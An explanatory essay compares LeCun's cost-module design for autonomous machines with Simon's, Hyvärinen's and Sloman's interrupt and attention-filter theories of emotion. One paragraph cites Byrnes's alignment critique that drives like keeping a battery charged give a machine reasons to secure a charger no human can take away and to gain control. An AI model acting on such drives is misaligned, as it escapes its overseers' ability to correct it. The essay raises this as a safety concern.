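# Emotions as interrupts and reconfigurations of the mind, and whether a cost module in a machine could have them

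## What is a cost module, and why would it give a machine emotions?

A cost module is a component in a proposed design for autonomous machines. It turns a state of the world into one number that measures how bad that state is for the machine, and the machine plans its actions to keep the number low. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and argued that machines of this kind will inevitably have the equivalent of emotions. In his account, emotions come from scoring present or expected situations. Older theories, going back to Herbert Simon's work in the 1960s, treat emotion as a change of control in which something interrupts what an agent is doing, takes over its attention and prepares it for another task.

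Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel down a corridor and comes across a fire. Its cost module assigns a high cost to the fire, and a higher one to predicted states in which the robot is closer to it. The robot may also stop planning the delivery, turn its sensors to the flames and prepare to back away. If LeCun is right, the robot's fear is the expectation of a high cost. If Simon is right, a robot that registered the high cost but went on planning its delivery would not yet be afraid. In animals the expectation and the change in activity usually occur together, and people rarely need to separate them when they talk about fear, but an engineer could build a robot that had only one of them.

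### The parts of the design

LeCun calls his text a position paper and grants that others had already formulated almost all of its ideas, so his contribution is mainly the way he assembles them. He starts by asking why people need so much less practice than machines to learn a skill. An adolescent learns to drive in about 20 hours. The best automated driving systems need millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of practice trials in simulation, according to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022). LeCun suspects that people need so little practice because they have a model of how the world works, which lets them foresee that a car will skid without having experienced it.

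The design gives a machine such a model and adds other modules. The perception module takes in sensor signals and estimates the current state of the world, such as a corridor, a parcel and flames ahead. The world model fills in what the sensors missed and predicts which states would follow from a given series of actions. It has to allow for several possible futures, since the fire may spread or die down. The actor proposes series of actions and sends the chosen ones to the motors. A short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states with their costs, which the cost module computes.

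The last module, the configurator, adjusts the parameters and attention of all the others for the task at hand and sets subgoals. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, say it allows tasks to be specified flexibly.

LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, which means that one can calculate how a small change in its input would change its output. If the predicted cost of a plan is high, the machine can therefore trace that cost back through the world model to the individual actions and calculate which way to adjust each one to lower the cost.

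### One number for discomfort

LeCun calls the output of the cost module "energy" and explains it as the agent's level of discomfort. High energy corresponds to pain, and low or negative energy to pleasure. For a state s the total cost is

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC, the "trainable cost", is the critic. Each of these is in turn a weighted sum of smaller submodules:

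IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

The intrinsic cost scores the immediate state using fixed submodules. In a robot, these would measure things like excessive force on the body, dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity, and a low battery. LeCun also suggests terms that reward standing up (for a robot with legs), new situations and the company of humans, and a term that makes human pain unpleasant to the machine. He argues that learning must not alter these submodules, because a machine that could retrain its own basic drives might drift towards bad behaviour.

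The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The memory stores past states, each with its time and intrinsic cost. To train the critic, the machine retrieves a past state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time afterwards, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the recorded cost. If smoke in a corridor has often preceded dangerous heat, the critic learns to give smoke a high cost, although smoke by itself may not trigger any intrinsic cost term. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), lecture notes that restate the design, describes culture, norms and other people as influencing the agent through changes in the critic.

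The configurator sets the weights u and v. Doubling the weight on heat makes the same fire count twice as heavily against a plan, even though the submodule that measures heat has not changed. LeCun is wary of letting the configurator adjust the intrinsic cost this way, since complicated adjustments could make the basic drives, including safety guardrails, hard to control. He would rather put the flexibility in the critic.

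The cost module adds all its terms into one total. Inside the module, a machine's equivalents of fear and hunger differ by which term is high, but for the planner they differ only in which actions would lower the total.

LeCun lists candidates for the intrinsic cost terms but does not write any of them as functions. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes objects that the terms LeCun lists are risky. A machine with a drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to secure a charger that no human can take away, and pain and curiosity create similar reasons to gain control. Byrnes is concerned with safety, but the missing functions also matter for emotion, because what the machine would fear, and how strongly, depends on them.

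### Planning with costs, and acting without them

In what LeCun calls Mode-2, the machine uses its costs to choose actions. Mode-2 is his counterpart to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 2", which is slow, deliberate thinking.

1. The perception module estimates the current state, and the cost module scores it.
2. The actor proposes a series of actions, say, rolling straight on to the delivery point.
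3. The world model predicts the series of states that would result. In some of them the robot is next to the flames.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores: F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]), where T is the last step that the plan covers.
5. The actor changes the actions so as to lower the sum. It can follow the gradient of the cost, or use a search method where the choices are discrete. Steps 2 to 5 may run many times.
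6. Once the plan has settled at a low cost, the actor carries out the first action or the first few, and discards the rest.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs for later training of the critic, and the whole procedure starts again from what the sensors now register.

Control engineers have long known this procedure as model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, unlike the classical one, the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function. An agent in ordinary reinforcement learning discovers the cost of an action by taking it, but *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* points out that LeCun's machine can predict the cost without acting.

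An example with invented numbers shows how a fire affects such a plan. Suppose the straight route has costs of 1, 8, 0, 0 and 0 over five steps, where the 8 is heat and the zeros come after delivery. A detour by the stairs costs 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The totals are 9 and 4, so the robot takes the stairs. If the configurator cuts the weight on heat to a quarter, the straight route's total falls to 3 and the robot rolls past the flames. The fire changes the cost of a route but doesn't interrupt the errand, and the robot delivers the parcel either way.

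Mode-1, the counterpart of Kahneman's fast "System 1", is simpler. A policy, a learned rule that maps states to actions, produces an action directly from the perceived state: a[0] = A(s[0]). LeCun states that this process uses neither the world model nor the cost. The cost module still scores the state and stores the result, but the score doesn't affect the choice of action. Mode-1 is useful because it takes little computation. The machine has only one world model, so it can think through only one complex task at a time, but it can run several policies at once.

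Costs can shape a policy before the machine has to act. The machine first solves a problem in Mode-2, then trains the policy to reproduce the actions it found, much as a person practises a skill until it needs no thought. A robot trained this way might jerk back from a flame at once. The sight of the flame would cause both the high cost and the jerk, but the high cost would not cause the jerk. Quick withdrawal from danger is among the most familiar signs of fear, and in this design it fits most naturally into the mode that does not use the cost to choose actions.

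Engineers have since built much of the Mode-2 loop. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a planner that runs candidate series of actions through a learned world model and compares each predicted end state with a picture of the goal. Its basic cost is the mean squared difference between their internal codes. The planner executes the first action of the best series, then plans again. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) instead gets the cost from a learned critic that estimates how far a state is from the goal.

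These costs measure distance from a goal, which is very different from pain or hunger. Both planners also score only the last predicted state, so a route through the flames would get the same score as a route around them if the world model predicted the same end state for both. LeCun's sum over every step would assign a higher cost to the route through the flames, but only if someone had written a term for heat.

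### The claim about emotions

Near the end of his paper, LeCun compares the modules with parts of the mammalian brain. He likens the intrinsic cost to structures that include the amygdala, a region deep in the brain with a large role in fear. What he calls instantaneous emotions, such as pain, pleasure and hunger, may come from brain structures that work like the intrinsic cost. Other emotions, such as fear and elation, may come from structures that anticipate outcomes as the critic does. He argues that because a cost module drives behaviour through a search for the best actions, machines of this type "will inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions", produced by the intrinsic cost or by the critic's anticipation of outcomes.

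LeCun uses the strong word "inevitably" in a passage he introduces as "somewhat speculative". He later made the point without that caution. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief LeCun says next-gen AI needs emotions to set goals*, he told a panel at Johns Hopkins University that emotions would be an "inseparable component" of the design of future systems.

The general idea predates 2022. The 2017 survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* cites 1998 work on emotion-triggered learning in robots. It also cites later work in which artificial emotions adjust the parameters of a robot's planning and control, which is closer to a change of control than to a score.

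An agent with a cost module evaluates states and acts on the evaluations, at least in Mode-2. To conclude that the agent has emotions, LeCun also needs the premise that evaluating and anticipating are enough for emotion when they guide action. He does not defend that premise. He relies on an analogy with the brain, which can show at most that animals with emotions also have something like a cost module. A designer could describe a thermostat as scoring temperatures and acting to improve the score, but few people would conclude that it has emotions. LeCun's agent does far more than a thermostat, since it predicts, compares plans and learns what to expect, but Simon's successors would dispute whether these are the abilities that emotion requires.

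A smaller difficulty is that many people would class two of his examples, hunger and pain, as drives or sensations. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, also separate hunger and physical discomfort from the emotion concepts they examined, mentioning them as other human states that a language model may represent. Without pain and hunger, the case for machine emotion rests mostly on the critic, and fear becomes the test case. But LeCun places fear in two parts of the design. He assigns it to the critic in the passage on emotion, but earlier he lists "instinctive fears" among the intrinsic terms and gives nearness to fire as a state that the intrinsic cost should score as bad. The robot in the corridor could therefore fear both the heat it already measures and the burning it predicts.

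### Working as an emotion and being felt

A state in a machine works like an emotion if it arises in the same sort of circumstances and has the same sort of effects on attention, planning and action. Whether the machine feels anything is a separate question. LeCun and Simon's followers disagree about how the robot's state works in the corridor example, and they could settle that disagreement and still not know whether the robot feels anything.

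Research on people and animals gives some reason to separate conscious feeling from the rest of an emotion. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* treats feeling as one component of an emotional state, alongside changes in heart rate, shifts of attention towards a threat and a readiness to freeze or run. These components often act together but can also operate partly independently. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* distinguishes emotion states from emotion concepts and emotional experiences, and holds that in animals researchers can validly study only the states. It discusses S.M., a patient who had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She did not acquire conditioned fear, and she handled snakes and spiders with no sign of alarm. Researchers can establish these facts about how fear works in her without first deciding what she felt.

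Sofroniew and colleagues make the same distinction for language models. They found internal patterns in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts, and strengthened some of them while the model chose between activities. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern on an activity raised its preference rating by an average of 212 points, on a scale like the one used for chess players. Strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered the rating by 303. They call this phenomenon "functional emotions" and state that it does not imply any subjective experience. Their sense of "functional" is looser than the one at issue between LeCun and Simon, because it covers behaviour modelled on how people act under the influence of an emotion. The experiment shows that one can test a claim about what an emotion-like state does inside a machine by changing the state and observing the behaviour.

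LeCun is similarly reserved about feeling. He declines to speculate on whether a version of his architecture could have something like consciousness, though he suggests the "highly-speculative idea" that in humans the illusion of consciousness is a side effect of a module like the configurator. He bases his claim that the machines will have emotions on what the cost module does, not on either of these remarks.

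## Why did Herbert Simon identify emotion with an interrupt?

Simon wanted to explain how a mind that can do only a few things at a time serves many needs. He found that it could do most of this without emotion. But some needs arise suddenly and cannot wait, so the mind must drop what it is doing to meet them. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) proposed that the mechanism for switching tasks in this way has the properties people usually ascribe to emotion.

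Simon was replying to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had written in 1963 that the idea of machines thinking as people do "reveals misunderstanding of human thought". Neisser found three features of human thinking missing from computer programs. Human thinking belongs to a process of growth and development, begins in an "intimate association with emotions and feelings", and nearly always serves several motives at once. Simon, who had helped to write programs that played chess, accepted most of this as a description of them. Emotion played almost no part in such programs, and most pursued a single top-level goal. He left growth for another paper and tried to show that a theory of the same general type could include emotions and multiple motives. He noted that his subject was human behaviour, not what computers might be capable of.

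### Many goals without emotion

Simon assumed that the central nervous system is basically serial. In a tenth of a second, about the time a simple reflex takes, its processes affect only roughly seven "chunks", which are familiar items such as a digit or a short word. Memorising a pair of nonsense syllables may take 30 seconds, and not much else can happen meanwhile. He cited the narrow span of attention as part of his evidence. He also argued from engineering that parts that run in parallel and depend on one another need a coordinator, which has to work serially. LeCun's machine fits the assumption when it plans, since it has only one world model.

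Simon also assumed that goals form a hierarchy. To walk to the 1400 block, a person repeats two routines, walking the length of a block and crossing an intersection, until they get there. Walking the length of a block itself consists of steps with the left foot and the right. Every step serves the goal at the top, which is why a program with this structure looks single-minded.

Such a system can still serve many goals, as long as it can stop working on one and start on the next. Simon listed four ways a task can end. The system may achieve its goal, for example by finding a checkmate. It may find a result that is good enough, such as a move that wins at least a pawn, which Simon called "satisficing". It may run out of time and take the best option so far, which he called "impatience", or give up after a set of methods has failed, which he called "discouragement".

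When a task ends, the system can take the next goal from a queue. This works if meeting all the needs takes only a small part of the available time, and if each need arises early enough. Hunger, for instance, must begin while the body still has enough stored food to last until it finds a meal. A regular need such as sleep can follow a fixed timetable instead.

The system can also pursue several aims within one task by judging each option on several criteria. Simon's example is a gentleman who wants roast beef for dinner, legally obtained and properly cooked, and wants to eat it with a knife and fork in his dinner jacket. Simon saw no need to single out one of these criteria as "the goal". Chess programs already chose moves this way, considering the safety and development of the pieces, control of the centre and the opponent's mobility. Simon thought the programs seemed more single-minded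 than people mainly because programmers had given them criteria that were too simple.

Simon used the word "motivation" for whatever controls attention at a given time, and he held that a serial system could respond to many needs without a special mechanism for emotion.

This puts Simon at odds with LeCun, whose cost module also weighs several criteria at once, by adding its terms into one total. The chess programs did much the same for the centre and the safety of the pieces. Some of Simon's criteria work as pass-or-fail tests (the programs considered only legal moves), whereas LeCun's terms trade off against each other. But on Simon's account, a robot that weighed the danger of fire against the length of a detour in every plan would be doing something a mind can do without emotion.

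### Needs with deadlines

An agent that queues its goals can't start on a new one until the current task ends, and some goals are worthless if the agent gets to them late.

Suppose the current task will take another c minutes, the new need takes r minutes to deal with, and the agent has d minutes before it is too late. A queue is good enough only if

c + r ≤ d

In the corridor example, say the delivery needs ten more minutes, retreating from the fire takes one, and the flames will reach the robot in three. The queue needs eleven minutes and the robot has three. Moving the fire to the front of the queue makes no difference, because the robot consults the queue only when it finishes something. If it can suspend the delivery, c drops out and the time it takes to notice the fire, n, replaces it:

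n + r ≤ d

Simon's two requirements for an interrupt system correspond to these two changes. First, some processing must go on continuously, or almost continuously, to notice when conditions call for an interruption. It runs beside the main task, although a single processor could manage both by switching rapidly between them. Second, the noticing program must be able to set the main task aside when an urgent need arises. The system may abandon that task or resume it afterwards.

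Psychologists' programs already contained simple interrupts. EPAM, a model of how people learn lists by rote, detected when the memory drum turned to show a new syllable, and it could interrupt its learning to process that syllable.

Simon thought that interrupts in people serve needs from three sources. The first is uncertain events in the environment, which produce "loud" stimuli that warn of danger. People are more likely to notice these stimuli when they are both intense and unexpected. The second is the body, which produces internal stimuli, usually to warn that it is running out of something. The third is memory, where an association can bring up a thought that interrupts as a noise would. Simon gives the arousal of anxiety as an example.

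He described the bodily case with thresholds. The level of a drive rises with the hours since the person last satisfied it. When the level reaches a threshold, the need becomes urgent and interrupts the current task. In symbols, drive i interrupts when

Lᵢ(h) ≥ θᵢ

where h is the number of hours and θᵢ is the threshold. The need with the smaller store in the body generally has the steeper rise. With invented numbers, if thirst rises by 5 points an hour, hunger by 2, and both have a threshold of 20, thirst will interrupt after four hours and hunger after ten. Until then both can wait in the queue.

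The drive level closely resembles one of LeCun's intrinsic cost terms, such as the one for a low battery, because both measure how bad the body's condition is. Simon's account adds a threshold at which the system interrupts whatever else it is doing.

### From interrupts to emotion

The argument so far shows that an agent with deadlines needs interrupts. To connect them with emotion, Simon turned to the effects of sudden, intense stimuli on people and animals.

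Such a stimulus disrupts the brain's usual electrical activity, which Simon took as a plausible sign that a new hierarchy of goals had replaced the old one. It often arouses the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions like heart rate, and people commonly call these bodily effects "emotion". People also tend to report feelings when it occurs. Simon argued that the change in the brain comes first and causes the arousal. His evidence was that animals still displayed normal emotional behaviour after surgeons had destroyed much of the connection between the central and autonomic nervous systems. He assumed that feelings come last, as the person senses the body's arousal.

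He then confined himself to the first step. He wrote little about arousal and set feelings aside almost entirely, so the paper leaves open whether a machine with an interrupt system would feel anything. In a footnote he also excluded intense aesthetic emotion, such as a listener may feel during a piece of music, because that arousal does not come from an interruption. He wrote in the same note that "emotion" names a mixed bag of phenomena that may have diverse mechanisms.

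These concessions make it hard to say whether Simon equated emotion with the interrupt or only linked the two. In the body of the paper he claims a close connection between the interrupt system and "much of what is usually called emotional behavior". In the conclusion he goes further and writes of "an interruption mechanism, that is, emotion". His evidence supports the weaker claim. EPAM interrupted itself whenever the drum turned, and few people would call it emotional. The music lover has an emotion without an interruption, and later critics would add calm emotions as another exception. Simon did establish that an agent with limited attention and urgent needs has a use for something that behaves much like fear.

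Simon also said that an interruption is usually helpful. Following the psychologist Donald Hebb, he distinguished interrupting behaviour from disrupting it. A trained soldier who hears an approaching aircraft stops what he is doing and begins a long, orderly series of actions. Behaviour is disrupted when the stimulus is both intense and persistent, because the stimulus then keeps interrupting the response to it. For example, a robot whose fire alarm restarted its escape planning every time the flames flickered would never escape.

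### Why practice makes a situation less emotional

An unskilled cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking it off to attend to the road. With practice, both the interruptions and the signs of emotion become rarer. Simon attributes this to two kinds of learning. The cyclist's responses improve as the cyclist learns not to overcorrect a wobble, which would cause another wobble and another interruption. The cyclist also acquires a better program for the main task, with the goal "Carry on the conversation while keeping your balance."

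In that new program, balance has become one of the criteria for the task. The skilled rider takes it into account all along and no longer has to interrupt the conversation to protect it, as a beginner does. Emotion fades as the criteria take over the concern from the interrupt system.

In LeCun's design, a machine with a good world model and a well-trained critic foresees most dangers and includes their costs in its plans. LeCun identifies fear with this kind of anticipation. But for Simon, anticipating a danger prevents the interruption, so the machine should become less emotional as it gets better at predicting costs. It would still need interrupts for whatever it failed to foresee.

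Simon applied the same reasoning to social life. Other people are the most active and unpredictable part of a person's surroundings, so dealing with them often requires an urgent response. As people grow up, they learn to notice more social cues that call for interruption, which makes company more emotional. They also learn to predict what others will do, which makes it less so. An experienced salesman finds customers less stressful for this reason. Simon thought, from common observation, that emotion in company grows through adolescence and then gradually declines, but he admitted that his theory did not predict this because the two kinds of learning have opposite effects.

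Simon was more definite about rats, arguing that a hungry rat searching a maze for food can also learn where it will get an electric shock, because the shock interrupts the search and redirects its attention. Making the rat hungrier should make it harder to interrupt, so it should learn less about anything unrelated to food. Simon reported no new experiment, but he found this consistent with earlier ones, in which animals learned without obvious reward mainly when no strong, irrelevant drive was active. Learning can also fail when an animal is interrupted and cannot meet the need in time, and its next response may then be hastier and worse. He pointed out that the classic laboratory methods for producing neurosis place excessive demands of this kind on the animal.

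### Interrupts in artificial agents

In *Painful intelligence*, Hyvärinen (2024) applies Simon's theory to AI agents as well as people. The book uses the theory of AI agents to explain human suffering. Hyvärinen opens the tenth chapter, *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, by asking why anyone would want to put emotions into a machine that could simply maximise its expected reward.

Hyvärinen answers that agents have limited information and computation. An agent that knew everything and could compute without limit might not need emotions, because its planner would always find the best course of action. Real agents encounter things they did not expect, and they cannot examine every plan. With four possible actions at each step, there are more than a million ten-step plans. It therefore makes sense for an agent to commit to one plan, as long as something can interrupt it.

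Hyvärinen imagines a person, or a robot, walking home and thinking about dinner when a car comes towards them at speed. Perception has to register that something may be dangerous, perhaps before it has identified the car. An alarm then has to reach the rest of the system, including the part carrying out the plan to walk home. Perceiving the car would not by itself raise that alarm. For Hyvärinen, as for Simon, the power to interrupt distinguishes an emotion from ordinary information processing.

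This leads him to separate fear, which includes the interruption, from the detection of a threat. In his *Summary of "Painful Intelligence"* (2024) he defines a threat as a prediction that a large frustration is sufficiently probable, where frustration means getting less reward than expected. An agent may detect a threat and carry on, because a further evaluation of the threat's importance and urgency determines whether to trigger the interrupt.

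LeCun describes fear as the critic's anticipation of a bad outcome, which is close to what Hyvärinen calls a threat but may fall slightly short of it. Hyvärinen's agent has to consider the whole range of possible rewards, while a critic that learns by reducing squared error will tend to predict the average future cost. A guaranteed cost of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of a cost of 100 have the same average, though only the second carries the risk of a large loss. But Hyvärinen also says evaluation helps set off the alarm, so his distinction does not show that costs are irrelevant to fear.

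Hyvärinen's categories differ from those of everyday speech. Physical pain is the strongest interrupt, but he does not class it as an emotion. A burning desire also interrupts, as when a shopper sees a favourite chocolate and forgets what they came for, and he is willing to call this an emotion even though psychologists usually don't. He excludes habits, because a person may hum whenever they walk down the street but rarely stops what they are doing because of an urge to hum. By this standard, a robot that had learned to jerk back from flames in LeCun's Mode-1 might have only a habit, unless the flames also halted its other work. Hyvärinen supports these distinctions with everyday examples and engineering arguments more than with experiments.

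The need for an alarm also brings the problem of how sensitive to make it. Hyvärinen turns here to signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether a doubtful signal is real. In a simple case, let p be the probability of danger, B the benefit of a correct alarm and F the cost of a false one. The alarm should sound when pB is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (B + F)

If a correct alarm does 99 times as much good as a false one does harm, the agent should interrupt itself whenever the chance of danger is above 1 per cent, and nearly all of its alarms at that level will be false. Hyvärinen describes a burglar alarm that wakes the household every night because its designer gives no weight to false alarms. The designer then penalises them so heavily that the alarm never sounds.

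An agent cannot simply switch its interrupts off at will, because they have to be able to break into deliberate thought. Hyvärinen compares weakening them to disabling a fire alarm because it is too loud. No single threshold for triggering them is best, because the harm done by a false alarm or a missed danger varies with the person and the situation. Evolution has left people readier to fear snakes and spiders than cars, although cars are much more dangerous in a modern city. The right threshold also depends on what the agent is doing. Aaron Sloman, who built on Simon's work, proposed an "attention filter" whose threshold can vary.

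## How does Sloman get emotions without an emotion module?

The attention filter is part of a larger design for a mind, and that design has no emotion module. Sloman, a philosopher who worked on AI at the University of Birmingham, included parts that produce motives, make plans, detect danger and monitor the agent's own thinking. An engineer would want each of these for reasons unrelated to emotion. But when the parts work together, a motive from one can disrupt the work of another in ways the agent may be unable to stop, and Sloman counted such states as emotions.

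Sloman and Croucher gave an early version of the idea in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981). They argued that when an agent fulfils or violates one motive, or only imagines doing so, this can disturb processes started by other motives. They also argued that understanding emotions requires studying motives and the architecture of the whole mind, meaning its parts, what each part does and how they connect.

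They claimed less than LeCun, who says that machines of his type will inevitably have the equivalent of emotions, although their title sounds similar. Sloman (2004) explained in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* that their argument concerned robots with limited resources in fast-changing surroundings. The mechanisms such a robot needs for intelligence would inevitably make emotional states possible, though the robot might spend most of its time in none of them.

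### Architecture first, emotions second

Sloman thought the everyday word "emotion" was too muddled to build on. In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, Sloman (2001) points out that people disagree about whether surprise and pain are emotions. Some people call love an emotion but also say they love their families when they are not in an emotional state.

A programmer who starts from a definition of emotion tends to choose a few typical behaviours and imitate them. Sloman himself wrote a program like this to teach programming. Its simulated robots could be glum, surprised, neutral or happy, and he called it "very shallow". If a program has a variable named "fear" and a rule that makes a robot flee when the variable is high, the robot's behaviour may look like fear, but the variable's name does not explain how fear works.

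Sloman proposed instead to specify an architecture, work out which states it can get into, and only then decide which of those states to call emotions. Whether a given animal or machine can be in such a state then becomes a factual question. Two animals may run from a threat in the same way, but on Sloman's method they are in different states if one has only an inborn escape reaction and the other understands what the threat could do to it. Chemistry changed in a similar way when the theory of atoms gave chemists a more exact way to define salt and water, which people had previously identified by their appearance and behaviour.

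In 2005, Sloman, Ron Chrisley and Matthias Scheutz recommended doing this systematically, by varying the mechanisms and the connections between them and working out which mental states each version allows. The result would be like a periodic table of minds, but much more complicated.

Sloman acknowledged a weakness in the method. Infinitely many architectures could produce the same behaviour, so even close observation of an animal cannot establish which one it has. He narrowed the choice by asking which designs could have evolved, could run on a brain with limited time and memory, and fit the known effects of brain damage. He still called his architecture for the human mind a conjecture.

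### Three layers and an alarm

Sloman's general scheme, CogAff, describes many possible minds. H-CogAff, his proposal for a normal human adult, has three layers that run at the same time.

In the reactive layer, a condition inside or outside the agent triggers a response directly. Sloman thought many insects managed with this layer alone, including termites, which build nests with air conditioning and nurseries. The deliberative layer can consider situations that do not exist yet, so an agent with this layer can compare plans before acting. The self-monitoring layer, which Sloman's student Luc Beaudoin named "meta-management", observes and evaluates the agent's own thinking and can partly control it. A person uses it when they notice they have been going over the same plan for ten minutes and decide to stop. No layer has complete control over the others.

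LeCun's Mode-1 and Mode-2 correspond roughly to the reactive and deliberative layers. Sloman also added an alarm system, because events can happen faster than an agent can plan. It takes in signals from all over the architecture and can send commands to many parts at once. To be fast, it reacts to simple patterns, which makes it "stupid", in Sloman's word, and prone to mistakes, though the agent may be able to train it. In the corridor, an alarm that reacted to flickering orange light would halt the robot and turn its cameras before the planner had identified the fire, but it might also do this in response to a sunset in a window.

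Sloman suggested that the human brain has several alarm systems, and he named the amygdala as part of one. In that role it helps redirect the whole system, whereas LeCun likens it to his intrinsic cost, whose job is evaluation. A resemblance to the brain therefore supports LeCun's account of emotion only if the amygdala contributes to fear mainly by evaluating.

Sloman sorted emotions by the layers they require, taking the terms "primary" and "secondary" from the neurologist Antonio Damasio.

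| Type | What it requires | Sloman's examples | A version in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | The reactive layer and an alarm | Being startled, freezing in terror | The robot stops dead at a burst of flame |
| Secondary | The deliberative layer as well | Apprehension, relief | The robot works out that its only exit may soon be on fire |
| Tertiary | The self-monitoring layer as well | Infatuation, humiliation | Safely outside, the robot tries to plan its next delivery, but the fire keeps taking over its planning |

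LeCun describes fear as the anticipation of a bad outcome, which is closest to a secondary emotion. Tertiary emotions, which involve a partial loss of control over attention, are furthest from his account. Sloman argued that an agent cannot lose control it never had, so he thought newborn babies might be incapable of tertiary emotions. He also called the three-way division somewhat superficial because it ignores how emotions develop over time. A flash of embarrassment, for example, is very different from jealousy that affects someone's life for years.

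In a Usenet post from around 1990, Sloman wrote that an agent needs self-monitoring mechanisms to feel an emotion, in addition to the mechanisms that produce the emotional state.

### How a motive reaches deliberate thought

The deliberative layer can consider only a few things at once, and deciding whether a new motive deserves attention already uses some of that capacity. An agent that stopped to assess every motive would get little else done. Sloman's solution was to use a quick, simple test to select which motives get a full assessment. *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) describes the stages a motive can go through.

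1. Some part of the agent detects a problem or an opportunity and produces a motive, for example to recharge a low battery.
2. A fast process gives the motive a level of insistence. This is a rough estimate of how important and urgent the motive is, made without any careful reasoning.
3. The attention filter compares the insistence with its current threshold. The threshold is high when the agent is busy with something important and urgent.
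4. If the insistence is too low, the motive stays outside deliberate thought. It may get through later, when the agent is less busy or the motive has become more insistent.
5. If the insistence is high enough, the motive surfaces. The agent can then assess it properly and decide whether to act on it, postpone it or reject it.

In symbols, a motive m surfaces at time t if

Iₘ(t) > θ(t)

where I is its insistence and θ is the threshold. With invented numbers, suppose a low battery has an insistence of 35 and a fire has 90. While the robot rolls down an empty corridor, its threshold is 20 and both would surface. While it crosses a junction full of moving trolleys, the threshold is 60 and only the fire gets through. Hyvärinen's formula for alarms gives a similar result, because a false alarm does more harm when the agent is busy.

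A motive that surfaces interrupts deliberate thought but does not yet change what the agent is doing. The robot may briefly consider its battery and then carry on with the delivery. In Simon's account, the noticing program could set the main task aside. Sloman's filter allows a smaller interruption, in which the agent only has to think about something else.

#### Insistence, importance and urgency

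Insistence is an estimate of importance and urgency, and it can be badly wrong. For example, someone might have an itchy mosquito bite at nine in the evening and a tax return due at midnight. The tax return is important and urgent and the bite is neither, but the itch keeps coming to mind, while the person may not think about the tax return until the next morning.

A goal can also be urgent without being important, or important without being urgent. Beaudoin and Sloman define a goal's importance by how much it matters to the agent for its own sake, or by what it helps to achieve. A step towards a very important goal may be unimportant if there are other ways to reach that goal. Urgency depends on time. At a quarter to five, someone who wants to catch the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes left, whether or not the journey is important. Other goals lose value gradually, such as handing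 in an essay that loses five marks for each day it is late.

An agent can discover these things by thinking about a goal, but it needs the insistence level before it has thought about the goal. The filter will therefore sometimes admit trivial motives and block vital ones. A designer could reduce these errors with a more careful estimate, but that estimate would take longer.

Beaudoin and Sloman also deny that an agent can always express the value of its goals as numbers on one scale. They describe an administrator who opposes any proposal that involves unjustified discrimination. He may just have a rule against it, without giving it a numerical value. Someone may also be unable to compare the value of staying healthy with that of staying on good terms with friends. If all goals were on one scale, anyone who preferred A to B and B to C would also have to prefer A to C, and Beaudoin and Sloman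 say that people's preferences do not work like this.

LeCun's cost module puts everything on a common scale. The argument is weaker against his design than it first appears, because the configurator can change the weights between comparisons. A machine that weighted health heavily at breakfast and company heavily at dinner could have circular preferences. In any case, Beaudoin and Sloman were describing how people assess goals, and a machine could use a single scale and still need a filter.

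### Grief when nothing is interrupting

Some motives keep getting through the filter when the agent would rather think about something else. Beaudoin coined the term "perturbance" for this in 1992. *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes* (Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin, 1996) describes perturbance as a partial or total loss of control of attention and uses the concept to analyse grief.

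*Why You Can't Stop Thinking About Them*, by Beaudoin, who blogs as luccogzest, reproduces a later and more exact definition from a paper he published with two colleagues in 2020. In a state of perturbance, motives tend to disrupt or otherwise influence deliberate thought, even if the agent were to try to prevent this. Perturbance is therefore a disposition, since the definition concerns what tends to happen and what would happen if the agent resisted. Just as a glass is fragile while it stands safely on a shelf, a person can be in a state of perturbance while nothing is disturbing them.

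A surgeon whose father died last month thinks only about the patient during a long operation. That evening she sees her father's handwriting on an old envelope and can't follow the conversation at dinner. If her grief consisted of interruptions, it would have stopped during the operation and started again that evening. On the 1996 analysis, she was grieving during the operation too. Sloman wrote in 2004 that such a disposition may show itself only rarely, when there is a reminder or when other demands on attention die down. Simon's interrupt is an event, so it is a poor model for an emotion that can last for months.

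The architecture also suggests why grief is so hard to stop. In the 1991 proposal, an agent trying to save a baby that has just died should consider dropping that goal and the actions that served it, which requires a record of which actions serve which goals. A simple robot might make this change in one step, but a widow has years of plans, habits and expectations that involve her husband, and many of them could easily go on producing motives she can no longer satisfy.

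Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996), in their *Commentary on "Towards a design-based analysis of emotional episodes"*, objected that the paper's treatment of grief was too narrow because it limited grief's role to a need for cognitive reorganisation and neglected other functions grief might have in a person's emotions and motives. They also criticised the concept of perturbance.

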